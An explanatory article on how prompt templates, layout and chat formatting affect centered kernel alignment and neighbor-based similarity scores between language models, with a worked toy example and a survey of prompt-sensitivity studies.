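# How prompt format affects measured similarity between the internal representations of language models

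## Comparing the inside of two language models, and where the prompt comes in

Representational similarity is a measure of how alike two neural networks are internally. To compute it for a pair of language models, researchers run the same texts through both, record the numbers each model produces while processing them, and score how well the two sets of numbers agree. The score depends on the models, the texts, and the prompt format. For example, a text can be given alone, after an instruction, or after a few worked examples. Changing the format changes the numbers inside both models, even though their weights (the parameters set by training) stay the same, so it can also change the score.

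Whether prompt format affects similarity scores matters because researchers often use these scores to test the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks with different objectives, training data and modalities (such as text or images) are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. On this view, images and sentences are partial projections of one underlying world, like the shadows in Plato's cave, and models that learn enough about the projections come to represent that world. If this is right, similarity scores should rise as models become larger and more capable. But if the scores also change with the prompt, part of any such trend could come from how the experimenters wrote their inputs. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) makes the general point that a representation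 depends on both the trained model and its input data, so the models alone are unlikely to explain all of the alignment. That data includes the prompt template, which is the fixed text and layout around every input.

### From a sentence to a row of numbers

A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model looks up a vector for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which mixes in information from other tokens and outputs an updated vector for every token. A token's vector at a given layer is called a hidden state, or activation, and in a large model it has thousands of entries. After the final layer, the model converts the last token's hidden state into probabilities for the next token. In most models that generate text, a token's hidden state can draw on earlier tokens but not on later ones.

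To compare two models, a researcher picks n texts and reduces each one to a single vector. The first model's vectors form the rows of an n × p matrix X, where p is the model's width. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) calls this matrix the model's representation at the chosen layer. The second model, given the same texts, produces a matrix Y. Row 17 of X and row 17 of Y belong to the same text, but column 5 of X has no particular counterpart in Y, and the two matrices may have different numbers of columns.

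The matrix has room for only one vector per sentence, but a sentence has many tokens. One option is to keep only the last token's hidden state, as Klabunde, Ben Amor and colleagues (2023) did in *Towards Measuring Representational Similarity of Large Language Models* for eleven models of about 7 billion parameters each. Different models split the same sentence into different numbers of tokens, so rows for individual tokens would not line up, but every model uses the last token's state to predict the next token. Klabunde and colleagues also used fixed prompts, because sampled text differs from run to run.

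The other common option is to average over all tokens. Huh and colleagues did that when they compared language models processing captions with vision models processing the matching images, because the last token of a bare caption had given them no strong signal. They then wrapped each caption in a template that ended where the model would have to name what the image shows. Using the last token again, they got trends similar to those from averaging, with slightly lower scores. This was a side experiment with one template, and it compared text with images, so it provides little evidence about pairs of language models. But the models and captions were the same both times, and the last token gave a strong signal only with the template.

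### Centered kernel alignment

Since the columns of X and Y do not correspond, subtracting one matrix from the other makes no sense. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) first compare the inputs within each model. They take the inner product of every pair of rows of X, which gives an n-by-n table K = XXᵀ whose entry (i, j) measures how similar the first model's vectors for texts i and j are. The second model gives a table L = YYᵀ in the same way. Both tables are n by n whatever the widths of the models, so one can compare them entry by entry.

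Before any of this, they subtract from each column its mean, which moves the center of the cloud of points to the origin. Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA) is then

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^{2}}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\;\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

where the double bars with an F stand for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The formula looks opaque, but an identity opens it up. Multiply K and L entry by entry and add up the products, and the total is exactly the numerator:

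$$\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}L_{ij}=\mathrm{tr}(XX^{\top}YY^{\top})=\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^{2}$$

By the same argument, with X in place of Y, the norm of XᵀX equals the norm of K. CKA is therefore the sum of the products of matching entries in K and L, divided by the norm of K times the norm of L. This is the cosine of the angle between the two tables when each is written as a vector of n² numbers. *SOTAlign* (2026) proves the same for kernels in general, where a kernel is any suitable rule for scoring how similar two inputs are. A CKA of 1 means the two tables are proportional. The score cannot go below 0 because the numerator is a squared norm.

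CKA does not change when all points shift by the same vector, because centering removes the shift. It also does not change under rotations and reflections, which preserve every inner product, or under uniform scaling, which multiplies the whole table of inner products by a constant and so leaves its direction unchanged. It does change when the points are stretched along some directions and not others. It also changes when only some of the points shift, as *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) notes, citing earlier work. According to *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), a distortion can change CKA even if it keeps all distances in the same order.

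Kornblith and colleagues argue that a similarity score should not ignore stretches, even though a following layer could undo any invertible linear map. They prove that a score that ignores all such maps gives the same result for any full-rank representation once the model's width is at least the number of inputs. Such a score would be useless with a width of 4,096 and a thousand texts. They add that the relative size of directions carries information, because networks that start training from different random weights still develop similar large directions.

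However, a few large directions can dominate the CKA score. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) lists this as a limitation and gives the example of one small model, BLOOM-560M, for which CKA and neighbor-based scores gave different rankings. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that duplicating units alone can make the CKA between two networks tend to zero, even when they compute the same function. Copying a unit many times has the same effect on the table K as stretching its axis.

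Chance also raises the score, so even unrelated representations get a positive one when the vectors are wide and the texts are few. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that this baseline grows roughly as width divided by number of inputs. Many studies also search all pairs of layers and report the best match, and a deeper model has more pairs to search, which raises the maximum further. To correct for both effects, they shuffle the rows of Y many times so that the texts no longer match, recompute the score each time (including the search over layers), and count only what exceeds the shuffled scores. After this correction, the convergence that CKA and similar global measures had shown largely disappeared, but agreement on which inputs are neighbors remained.

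Width and depth stay fixed when only the prompt changes, so comparing two prompts on the same pair of models avoids the crudest form of both problems. It may not avoid them entirely, because the chance baseline depends in practice on how many directions the hidden states' variance is spread across, and a prompt could reduce that number.

### Neighbors and rank correlations

Mutual nearest-neighbor overlap discards most of the table and keeps only who is close to whom. For each text i, find the k texts with the most similar vectors in the first model, then do the same in the second, and count how many appear in both sets:

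$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\lvert N_k^{X}(i)\cap N_k^{Y}(i)\rvert}{k}$$

Here N^X is the neighbor set in the first model and N^Y is the set in the second. Huh and colleagues turned to this score after CKA showed only a very weak trend. They reasoned that CKA is too strict for their purpose, because it may not matter whether two models agree on exactly how similar an orange is to Bill Gates. They used k = 10 and 1,024 image-caption pairs, so the overlap expected by chance is about 0.01.

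Measured similarity depends heavily on the choice of input set. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, kept k at 10 and raised the number of candidate neighbors from 1,024 to 15 million, and the overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In a small set, two models can agree on a neighbor because nothing closer is available. The drop was in comparisons of images with text, and the overlap between models of the same modality held steady as the set grew.

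If a prompt template adds the same vector to every hidden state, neighbor overlap might change, but CKA will not. Researchers usually find neighbors by cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two vectors measured from the origin. Klabunde and colleagues note in their survey that neighbor scores of this kind can change when all the vectors shift together.

Representational similarity analysis is older than both. *Representational similarity analysis* (2008) proposed it in neuroscience to relate brain recordings to computational models whose units have no obvious match among the recording channels. Like CKA, it starts with a table of similarities between all pairs of inputs in each system. It then lists the entries on one side of each table's diagonal, so that each pair counts once, and correlates the two lists. The original version uses a rank correlation, so only the order of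 the similarities matters, not their size.

No similarity score is best for everything. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 scores on sets of models in which some pairs were independently expected to be more alike than others. CKA ranked first on language models, eighth on vision models and eleventh on graph networks. The language models were classifiers, and no test varied the prompt, so the ranking is a reason to take CKA seriously but doesn't guarantee that it handles prompts well.

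### Where the prompt enters

Information flows only forward through the text, so words added before an input can change the hidden states of all its tokens, while words added after it only add new tokens at the end. A closing phrase such as "Answer:" therefore has no effect on an average over the input's own tokens. If a researcher uses the last token instead, they will be reading the state of the phrase's colon, which has to contain the information the model needs to predict its next word.

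Averaging over the whole prompt can also make the representation depend on text length, even if the model has not understood the instruction. The tokens of an opening instruction have identical hidden states for every input, since nothing that varies comes before them. If all the inputs are equally long, including these tokens in the average adds a constant and shrinks the rest by a constant factor, and CKA ignores both. If the lengths differ, short inputs end up closer to the instruction's average than long ones do.

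There is also evidence that the choice of inputs can change which models count as most similar. Klabunde and colleagues measured the similarity between pairs of models on a set of commonsense puzzles and again on a set of programming problems. The two sets of similarity scores correlated at only 0.34 on average. However, the puzzles and the programming problems differ in both content and format, and their effects can't be separated in this experiment. Most studies of model similarity use a single prompt format throughout.

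### Layout, presentation and instruction

"Prompt format" is a loose term, and people use it for at least three different kinds of change. Take one film review and a plain prompt around it:

```
Decide whether the review is positive or negative.
Review: The plot drags, but the acting is superb.
Answer:
```

A layout change alters only spacing, separators, casing or arrangement and keeps the meaning:

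```
DECIDE WHETHER THE REVIEW IS POSITIVE OR NEGATIVE. || REVIEW - The plot drags, but the acting is superb. || ANSWER -
```

A presentation change poses the same task in another way. Here two worked examples replace the instruction, which makes the prompt few-shot where it was zero-shot before:

```
Review: A waste of two hours.
Answer: negative
Review: I laughed from start to finish.
Answer: positive
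Review: The plot drags, but the acting is superb.
Answer:
```

An instruction change asks the model to do something different with the same item:

```
Translate the review into French.
Review: The plot drags, but the acting is superb.
Answer:
```

The distinction matters because a drop in similarity means something different in each case. New separators should not change how a model sorts reviews, so if they change a cross-model score by much, a good deal of that score reflects something other than how the two models represent reviews. With a new instruction, a drop may be legitimate. Judging a review requires its verdict while translating it requires its words, and two models could resemble each other on one task but not the other. Worked examples are harder to classify because the task stays the same, but the model now has to infer it, and the examples add content of their own.

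The boundaries between these categories are also blurry. A chat template, the special tokens and role markers used to format a chat model's input, counts as a layout change because it doesn't alter the wording. But its effect may be closer to that of an instruction, because developers train chat models to behave differently after those markers.

### Four reviews at the corners of a square

A toy example shows how a prompt can change CKA. Suppose the input set is four reviews and each hidden state has two entries. The first entry is 1 for a favorable review and −1 for an unfavorable one. The second is 1 for a film and −1 for a book. The four points are (1,1), (1,−1), (−1,1) and (−1,−1), the corners of a square. They are the same in models A and B, so CKA between the models is 1.

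Suppose we now prompt both models for the verdict, and this stretches the first axis of model A's representations threefold but leaves model B's unchanged. In model B, the favorable film review has inner products of 2, 0, 0 and −2 with the four reviews, starting with itself. In model A, these become 10, 8, −8 and −10. The other three rows of each table contain the same numbers in a different order. The products of matching entries add up to 40 per row and 160 in all. The norms of the tables are √32 for model B and √1312 for model A, and dividing 160 by their product gives 0.78.

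If the prompt stretches the first axis in both models, the two tables are identical again and CKA returns to 1. If it stretches the verdict axis in model A and the film-or-book axis in model B, CKA is 288/1312, or 0.22. Rotation doesn't change CKA, so the result depends on which reviews move apart, not on how the axes are numbered.

| What the new prompt does | CKA between A and B | Overlap of nearest neighbors (k = 1) |
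|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | no answer: neighbors tie |
| Stretches the verdict axis threefold in A only | 0.78 | no answer: neighbors tie in B |
| Stretches the verdict axis threefold in both | 1 | 1 |
| Stretches the verdict axis in A and the film-or-book axis in B | 0.22 | 0 |
| Shifts all points by 3 along the verdict axis in A and by 3 along the other axis in B | 1 | 0 |

If only one model reacts, CKA in this example stays above 1/√2 (about 0.707), however large the stretch. When the two models stretch different axes, CKA can fall toward 0. The last row of the table shows that shifts alone can change neighbor overlap. The two shifts leave both squares intact, so CKA stays at 1, but they change the angles from the origin, and the two models no longer agree on any point's nearest neighbor.

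Model A's representations before and after the stretch have a CKA of 0.78. This is a within-model comparison, as in most experiments on prompts. In the rows where both models stretch an axis, each model has this same within-model score, but the cross-model CKA is 1 in one row and 0.22 in the other. A within-model score measures how much a prompt changes one model's representations, but not whether the other model's representations change in the same way.

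The effect of a prompt change on each model limits how much the CKA between the two models can change. CKA is the cosine of an angle, and these angles obey the triangle inequality, so the angle between two models can grow or shrink by at most the sum of the angles between each model's representations under the two prompts. If two models agree perfectly under one prompt and each has a within-model CKA of 0.78 between prompts, each model's representations shift by about 39 degrees. The angle between the models can then reach about 77 degrees, which is a CKA of 0.22. Real models rarely start from perfect agreement, and the limit can then be loose even when the prompt has little effect on either model. For example, if two models have a CKA of 0.60 under one prompt and each has a within-model CKA of 0.99 between prompts, their CKA under the second prompt can be anywhere from 0.35 to 0.80.

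## What prompt format does to model outputs

Most of the early evidence that prompts matter comes from models' outputs rather than their hidden states. A prompt that changes the next-token probabilities must also change the hidden state that produces them, but it may not change a similarity score. For example, shifting the hidden states by the same amount for all inputs does not change CKA, but it can bias a model toward the answer "A" and sharply reduce its accuracy on a multiple-choice test. Studies of outputs can therefore show which prompt changes are worth examining, but not how much those changes affect the similarity between two models.

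### Asking for the reasoning first

One of the best-known prompt changes gets the model to write out its reasoning before it answers. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) did this by showing the model eight solved math problems, with the intermediate steps written out, before each new problem. The standard examples they compared these with gave only the final answers. The comparison covered five model families, with sizes from 350 million to 540 billion parameters. On GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math problems, the chain-of-thought examples more than doubled the accuracy of the largest GPT and PaLM models. Accuracy improved only in models with around 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical reasoning and scored lower than with the standard examples.

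The written steps themselves seem to be what improves accuracy in chain-of-thought prompting. Accuracy was about the same as with the standard prompt when the examples put the reasoning after the answer, and when the model wrote a row of dots instead of the reasoning. At the last token of the prompt, the model has not yet written any steps. Comparing hidden states there might detect that the model is about to reason, but would miss most of what the reasoning changes. The same caution applies to the fourteen-model test described later, which includes a chain-of-thought instruction among its formats.

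Later models seem to gain less from such prompts. In *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (2024), the largest gain on any benchmark, with all models combined, was 2.78 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. One possible reason is that many models now reason in writing even when not asked to. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, tested this on 29 open-weight models of up to 35 billion parameters. They compared chain-of-thought answers with two kinds of direct answer. For a "requested" answer, they told the model to give only the final answer. For a "forced" answer, they also wrote the opening of the model's reply and cut the model off after 16 tokens.

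On GSM8K, 43% of the models' requested answers ran past 16 tokens, and most of these contained reasoning. The most accurate model in the study was Qwen4-Max, a commercial system run with its built-in reasoning mode off. On a set of competition math problems, chain-of-thought prompting raised its accuracy by 2.7 points over its requested answers and by 16.0 points over its forced ones. So written reasoning helps a good deal, but asking for it adds little when the model would have reasoned anyway.

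Few-shot examples can mislead in a similar way. When Ariel and colleagues showed the models five GSM8K problems with bare answers, the share of long requested answers fell from 43.7% to 4.0%, and average accuracy dropped by 5.67 points. With forced answers, which leave no room for reasoning in either case, the same five examples raised accuracy by 2.87 points. The examples had taught the models a style of answering as well as the task, so anyone who compares few-shot with zero-shot representations changes both at once.

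### Separators, casing and spacing

Chain-of-thought prompts predictably change accuracy because they change what the model is supposed to write. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) found in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* that layout changes often affect accuracy too, although they should not.

Their method starts from a small grammar of prompt formats. A prompt consists of fields, each with a descriptor such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and a slot for the text. The grammar varies the separators, the spacing, the casing of the descriptors and the numbering of the options, but never the words. For each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, the researchers drew 10 formats at random. They kept the worked examples and their order fixed, and counted the model as correct if it gave the right answer a higher probability than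 any other valid option. The spread is the accuracy under the best format minus the accuracy under the worst.

The median spread in accuracy between the best and worst formats was 7.5 points, and the largest for LLaMA-2-13B was 76. One task was to sort passages into four kinds of stereotype. Replacing the colons after "passage" and "answer" with spaces raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. Random guessing would get 25%, so the first format consistently biased the model toward wrong labels. A search over 320 formats on the larger LLaMA-2-70B found a median spread of 17.1 points and a maximum of 87.6. These figures compare extremes and grow as researchers try more formats, so they overstate the effect of a typical format change.

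A more serious problem for comparisons between models is that the better of two formats often differs from model to model. When one format beat another on LLaMA-2-7B, it also did so on LLaMA-2-13B only 57% of the time and on Falcon-7B only 56% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Even for Falcon-7B and its instruction-tuned version, the same format was better only 61% of the time. A leaderboard that uses one format therefore partly measures how well each model suits that format. For example, when either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points under one format, the other led by at least 2 points under a different format 14% of the time.

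If prompt format affects hidden states the way it affects outputs, giving both models the same template won't cancel the template's effect. The same prompt could stretch one axis in model A and a different axis in model B, as in the toy example.

Sclar and colleagues also tested whether a prompt's format can be identified from a model's hidden states. They took LLaMA-2-7B's final-layer hidden state at the last prompt token, for 1,000 inputs in each of 10 formats, and trained a probe (a set of decision trees) to predict the format. Using only the 100 directions along which the hidden states varied most, the probe was right at least 98% of the time on all 31 tasks analyzed, compared with 10% for guessing. In tasks where the top two directions alone separated the formats well, the spread in the model's accuracy across formats also tended to be larger, with a correlation of 0.42 for prompts with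 one worked example and 0.56 for prompts with five.

So the hidden states clearly differ by format, but this doesn't mean that format changes CKA. The probe was given all ten formats together, and it would succeed just as well if each format only added its own constant vector to every input's hidden state, which CKA ignores. Testing for a change in CKA would require comparing how the inputs are arranged within each format, which the probe did not do. The link with accuracy doesn't show a change in CKA either, since a constant shift can also change which answer a model gives.

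### One character, and newer models

The 2023 models were small by current standards, and several had no instruction tuning. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested instruction-tuned models inside their usual chat templates. They varied the single character that separates the worked examples from each other, trying 30 options that included the newline, the comma and the hash sign. The table shows accuracy in percent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, and the spread on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions.

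| Model | MMLU, best separator | MMLU, worst separator | Spread on MMLU | Spread on ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52 | 34 | 18 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65 | 42 | 23 | 2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60 | 31 | 29 | 10 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 80 | 64 | 16 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | 79 | 33 | 46 | not given |

The researchers could put any of the compared models at the top of the MMLU ranking by choosing the separator. But the effect depends heavily on the benchmark, and a few separators that lower scores account for much of it. GPT-4o averaged 69% over all 30 separators, so its 33% with a question mark as the separator was an outlier.

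Part of the trouble may be that the model fails to detect where one example ends and the next begins. Adding a line that named the separator raised Qwen2.5-7B's average MMLU accuracy by 14 points. In a task where Llama-3.1-8B looked up a key in a list, separating the examples with newlines instead of spaces increased the model's attention to the right key by 25%. Attention controls how much information flows to a token from each earlier token, so in this case the layout changed what the model computed from the examples and did more than add a constant vector.

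Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, tested five recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini Flash. Eliav wrote the same invented facts as markdown, plain text, prose and tables, and asked the models to recall them from documents of increasing length. Recall stayed near perfect up to roughly 64,000 to 128,000 tokens, then fell by an amount that depended on the format. One model's accuracy differed by 48 points between formats at 128,000 tokens, but no format was best for every model and length. In a second experiment, the models had to obey many rules at once. By 80 rules, no model obeyed all of them in any format, whether the rules were in the system prompt or the user's message. Format seems to matter most when a task is close to the limit of what the model can do, and much less when the task is easy or far too hard.

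### How much of this is scoring?

A benchmark score depends on the scoring method as well as the model. If a template leads a model to write "the second option" where the scorer expects "B", a correct answer counts as wrong. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that such scoring errors explain much of the sensitivity to prompt format that earlier studies reported. They ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 templates each. They scored the answers both with the usual automatic methods, such as comparing the probabilities of the answer options, and with another language model that judged whether each answer meant the same as the correct one.

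On ARC-Challenge, the standard deviation of Gemma-2's accuracy across templates fell from 28 points to half a point. The researchers also ranked the models under each template and correlated the rankings. The table gives the average correlation for the same four open models under both kinds of scoring. A correlation of 1 means that the models rank in the same order under every template.

| Benchmark | Usual scoring | Judge model |
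|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |

On the MATH benchmark, the usual scorer already recognizes equivalent formulas, and the correlation over all seven models was 0.96 with either method. This supports the objection, since a careful automatic scorer removed the problem without a judge. But on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the rankings remained unstable even with the judge. With only four models, a single swap in the ranking changes the correlation a lot.

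Some of the results from 2023 are consistent with this. When Sclar and colleagues required the output to begin with the exact expected answer, the median spread rose to between 12 and 28 points, depending on the model. Accuracy under this rule also correlated with how often the model gave any valid answer. Their main results avoid that problem by comparing the probabilities of only the valid options, but Hua and colleagues consider that method unreliable too. The two studies also used different models and kinds of template, so the newer one does not show what the older models would have scored with a judge.

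Average accuracy can also stay stable while individual answers change. Hua and colleagues had people check the answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates. The model was either right every time or wrong every time on 73% of the questions. On the other 27%, correctness depended on the template, and on GPQA Diamond that share was 48%. Such changes can cancel out in average accuracy but may still affect representational similarity, which depends on how individual inputs relate to each other.

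Changing the form of a question demands more of a model than changing its punctuation, and this kind of presentation change also affects results when judge models score the answers. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, rewrote nearly 12,000 multiple-choice questions as true-or-false, fill-in-the-blank and open questions, and used three judge models to score the last two kinds. GLM4-9B answered only 12% of the questions correctly in all four forms. Fine-tuning on all four forms raised this to 20%, while training on multiple choice alone helped little. Some of the inconsistency is unavoidable, because a model can guess the answer to a true-or-false question but not to an open one, and the rewriting sometimes changed the correct answer.

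The evidence suggests that layout affects the average accuracy of current models less than the 2023 figures imply. Ariel and colleagues drew 24 templates at random for their chain-of-thought experiments. When two models were compared under two of these templates, the same model gained more from chain-of-thought under both in 92% to 96% of cases on the three main benchmarks. Switching from requested to forced answers reversed the order for about one pair in five.

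The scoring objection does not apply to hidden states. A judge treats "B" and "the second option" as the same answer, which is right for measuring knowledge. But the two begin with different words, so the model must have been in a different state just before writing them. A study of last-token representations should treat that difference as real, even though it would be a scoring artifact in a study of accuracy. Finding that a model gives equivalent answers under every template therefore doesn't guarantee that its hidden states are equally stable.

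### When different models write alike

A few studies compare models' outputs with each other rather than scoring their accuracy against an answer key, which is closer to the question of representational similarity. Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, asked fourteen models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, with and without the models' chat templates. They used an embedding model to turn every answer into a vector that summarizes its meaning, then plotted the vectors in two dimensions. With the templates, most answers from all the models described time as a river or a weaver. Without them, the answers also described time as a mirror, an architect, a currency or a shadow, and the points were much more scattered.

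The chat template made different models look more alike, although the request and the weights were unchanged. But the test used only one request, and the result is a plot without a numerical score. Some of the scatter may simply come from chat models not treating the text as a request without their template. In the same study's main experiment, sixteen models continued neutral openings (such as "Actually,") without a template, and 6.8% of the outputs degenerated into repeated phrases.

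That experiment also showed that the assistant role can hide large differences between model families. Without a chat template, GPT-OSS models wrote about programming or mathematics more than half the time, while Llama models most often wrote literature. A simple classifier could identify the model family from the embedding of a single output with 80% accuracy. With a chat template, the models often responded to the same openings by briefly asking what the user wanted.

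In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) found that an assistant-style prompt makes answers more uniform even in base models, which have learned to continue text but have had no training to follow instructions. They had three base models complete metaphors on five topics after one of three prompts: a plain opening, three example metaphors, or the plain opening with "Sure! Happy to help." in front. The assistant-style opening produced the most uniform answers in all three models. With it, Llama 3.1 8B called time a river in 87% of its answers, whereas with the plain opening its metaphors ranged from rubber bands to worms.

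The researchers also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about a thousand examples, including one food metaphor for each topic, such as time as a sandwich. The model did not adopt these metaphors, and its most common metaphor for time was still a river. It learned an implausible metaphor only after the training data repeated it five to seven times. Like the earlier results, this suggests that the preferences, at least for metaphors, come mostly from pretraining, and that prompts and chat training bring them out.

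A prompt can make each model's answers more uniform without making different models answer alike. The assistant-style opening narrowed the answers of all three base models, and all three most often described doubt as a shadow and language as a bridge. They differed on time, which Llama most often described as a river and OLMo 3 and Qwen3 as a thief.

### Separating the model from the wrapper

In their comparison of training stages, Fortier and colleagues avoided comparing base models directly with their chat versions. A base model needs a specially written prompt to give a coherent answer, so any difference could come from the prompt instead of the chat training. The usual practice of giving each model its preferred format has the same problem, because the format changes along with the model.

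In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) varied alignment and prompt format independently. They collected 120 pairs of models, each consisting of a base model and an aligned model, meaning one further trained to follow instructions and suit human preferences. They ran both kinds of model with plain text and with the aligned model's chat template. The task was to predict 10,050 decisions that people had made in games of bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and repeated cooperation. The researchers correlated the probability each model gave to each choice with what people did, and the model with the higher correlation counted as the better predictor.

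A little algebra shows why this helps. Let *s*(B, plain) be the base model's score with plain text, *s*(A, chat) the aligned model's score with the chat template, and so on. The difference between the models in their preferred formats is then

$$s(B,\text{plain})-s(A,\text{chat})=\big[s(B,\text{plain})-s(A,\text{plain})\big]+\big[s(A,\text{plain})-s(A,\text{chat})\big]$$

The first bracket changes only the model and the second changes only the format. A study that runs the base model only on plain text and the aligned model only with the chat template measures the sum of the two brackets but can't separate them. Also running the aligned model on plain text provides the term needed to separate them. Running the base model with the chat template shows whether the gap between the models is the same in both formats. If it isn't, the effect of the training depends on the format, and no single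 number describes it.

| Format for the base model | Format for the aligned model | Base wins per aligned win | Share of comparisons the base model won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Chat | 9.7 | 91% |
| Plain | Plain | 5.0 | 83% |
| Chat | Chat | 5.3 | 84% |

The base models won clearly in every row, even with a chat template they had never seen in training. Shapira and colleagues conclude that the advantage comes from the weights, not the format. They are right about the direction of the advantage, but its size seems to depend on the format, since the ratio was almost twice as high when each model had its preferred format. However, a count of wins does not split into parts as neatly as the scores in the equation do. The researchers also excluded pairs in which a model gave too little probability to the valid choices, so the rows may not cover exactly the same pairs.

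This experiment measured how well models predict people, but the same design can be used to study similarity between models. Suppose a researcher gives a base model plain text, gives its chat version the same text in a chat template, and finds a low CKA between their hidden states. Either the chat training or the template could be responsible. Comparing the two models on plain text removes the difference in format, and comparing the chat model's hidden states with and without the template shows the template's effect when the weights stay the same.

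## How similarity studies choose their prompts, and why the choice is seldom tested

Most similarity studies use a single prompt format, but the format varies a good deal from study to study.

### What the models are given

Klabunde and colleagues wrote one template for each of their two input sets. For the commonsense puzzles, the prompt contained an instruction to fill in a blank, the sentence, and two options, and ended with "Answer: Option", so the next token should be 1 or 2. For the programming problems, the prompt was the start of a Python function, with a comment describing what the code should do. Neither template included worked examples. Because the researchers kept only the last token's hidden state, they compared the models just before they would pick a digit on the puzzles and just before they would write code on the programming problems. This may partly explain why the two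 sets of scores agreed so poorly.

They list their use of a single prompt format as a limitation, since the format may influence the similarity of models. They note that earlier work had shown that prompts affect outputs, but that nobody had studied their effect on representations in detail.

Huh and colleagues mostly used bare captions, but they added surrounding text in a smaller experiment testing whether language models arrange colors the way human perception does. Because a color word alone is a very short text, they placed each of 20 color words in three short sentences and averaged the resulting vectors. Averaging makes the result less dependent on any one sentence, but it also hides how much the vectors differ from sentence to sentence.

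*Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (Potter, Eisape and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger comparison. It covers all 276 pairs of 23 open-weight models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, counting each model paired with itself. The study used four input sets: 1,000 samples of Wikipedia text (WikiText), 1,319 GSM8K problems, 1,000 harder math problems (MATH) and 817 questions that test truthfulness (TruthfulQA). For each pair of models, Potter, Eisape and colleagues computed linear CKA on last-token states between every layer of one model and every layer of the other, then averaged the scores across all layer pairs.

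On WikiText the scores ranged from 0.106, between the 4-billion and 12-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3, to 0.92, for Phi-4 compared with itself. A model can score below 1 against itself because the average includes comparisons of its early layers with its late ones. The low Gemma score is more surprising, since models from the same family usually scored higher than unrelated ones. The Gemma models also scored low against most other models.

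The similarity scores from GSM8K and WikiText agreed less than most other versions of the score did, but on all four input sets, more similar pairs of models cooperated better. In a game where one model gave a one-word hint and its partner guessed the word, Potter and colleagues estimate 66% more correct guesses at the highest WikiText similarity than at the lowest. After brainstorming together, similar pairs also wrote less varied stories, biographies and haiku, with no clear difference in quality. These results are correlations, but they held up when the researchers controlled for model size, family, tokenizer and whether the two models were identical. In one of the four cooperation games, the link disappeared once they controlled for how alike the players' choices were.

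The reported robustness checks change the CKA variant, the averaging over layers, the input set and the randomness of the models' answers, but not the text around the inputs. The games were chat conversations, so if a chat template changes which models look alike, similarity scores computed with the template might predict cooperation better or worse than scores computed without it.

| Study | Inputs | Text around each input | Hidden state used | Other wrappers tried |
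|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huh and colleagues (main experiment) | 1,024 image captions | none | average over tokens | one, with the last token |
| Klabunde and colleagues | puzzles, programming problems | one template per input set | last token | none |
| Potter and colleagues | four sets of texts and questions | none described | last token | none described |

Of the three, only Huh and colleagues varied the wrapper, and they did so once, in a comparison of text with images.

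### How much the inputs matter

A template becomes part of what the model reads, so if changing the inputs changes similarity scores, changing the template plausibly does too. There is much better evidence about the effect of inputs than about the effect of templates.

The broadest test used vision models. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024), Ciernik and colleagues ran 64 of them on 23 image datasets, computed the CKA of every pair of models on each dataset, and correlated the scores between datasets. The correlation averaged 0.756 (standard deviation 0.124), so pairs that are similar on one dataset tend to be similar on another, but with many exceptions. Scores from medical images and photographs of aircraft correlated poorly with those from almost any other dataset. Scores were most consistent among self-supervised models, which learn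 from images without labels, and least consistent between models trained on labeled categories and models trained on images with text.

Similarly accurate models had similar representations on datasets limited to one domain, but on ImageNet, which covers many kinds of object, many pairs of accurate models had dissimilar representations. Ciernik and colleagues conclude that the Platonic Representation Hypothesis holds for some datasets and not for others. They also write that pairwise similarities "rarely transfer" between datasets, which seems too strong for an average correlation of 0.756. The phrase fits the size of the scores better than their ranking.

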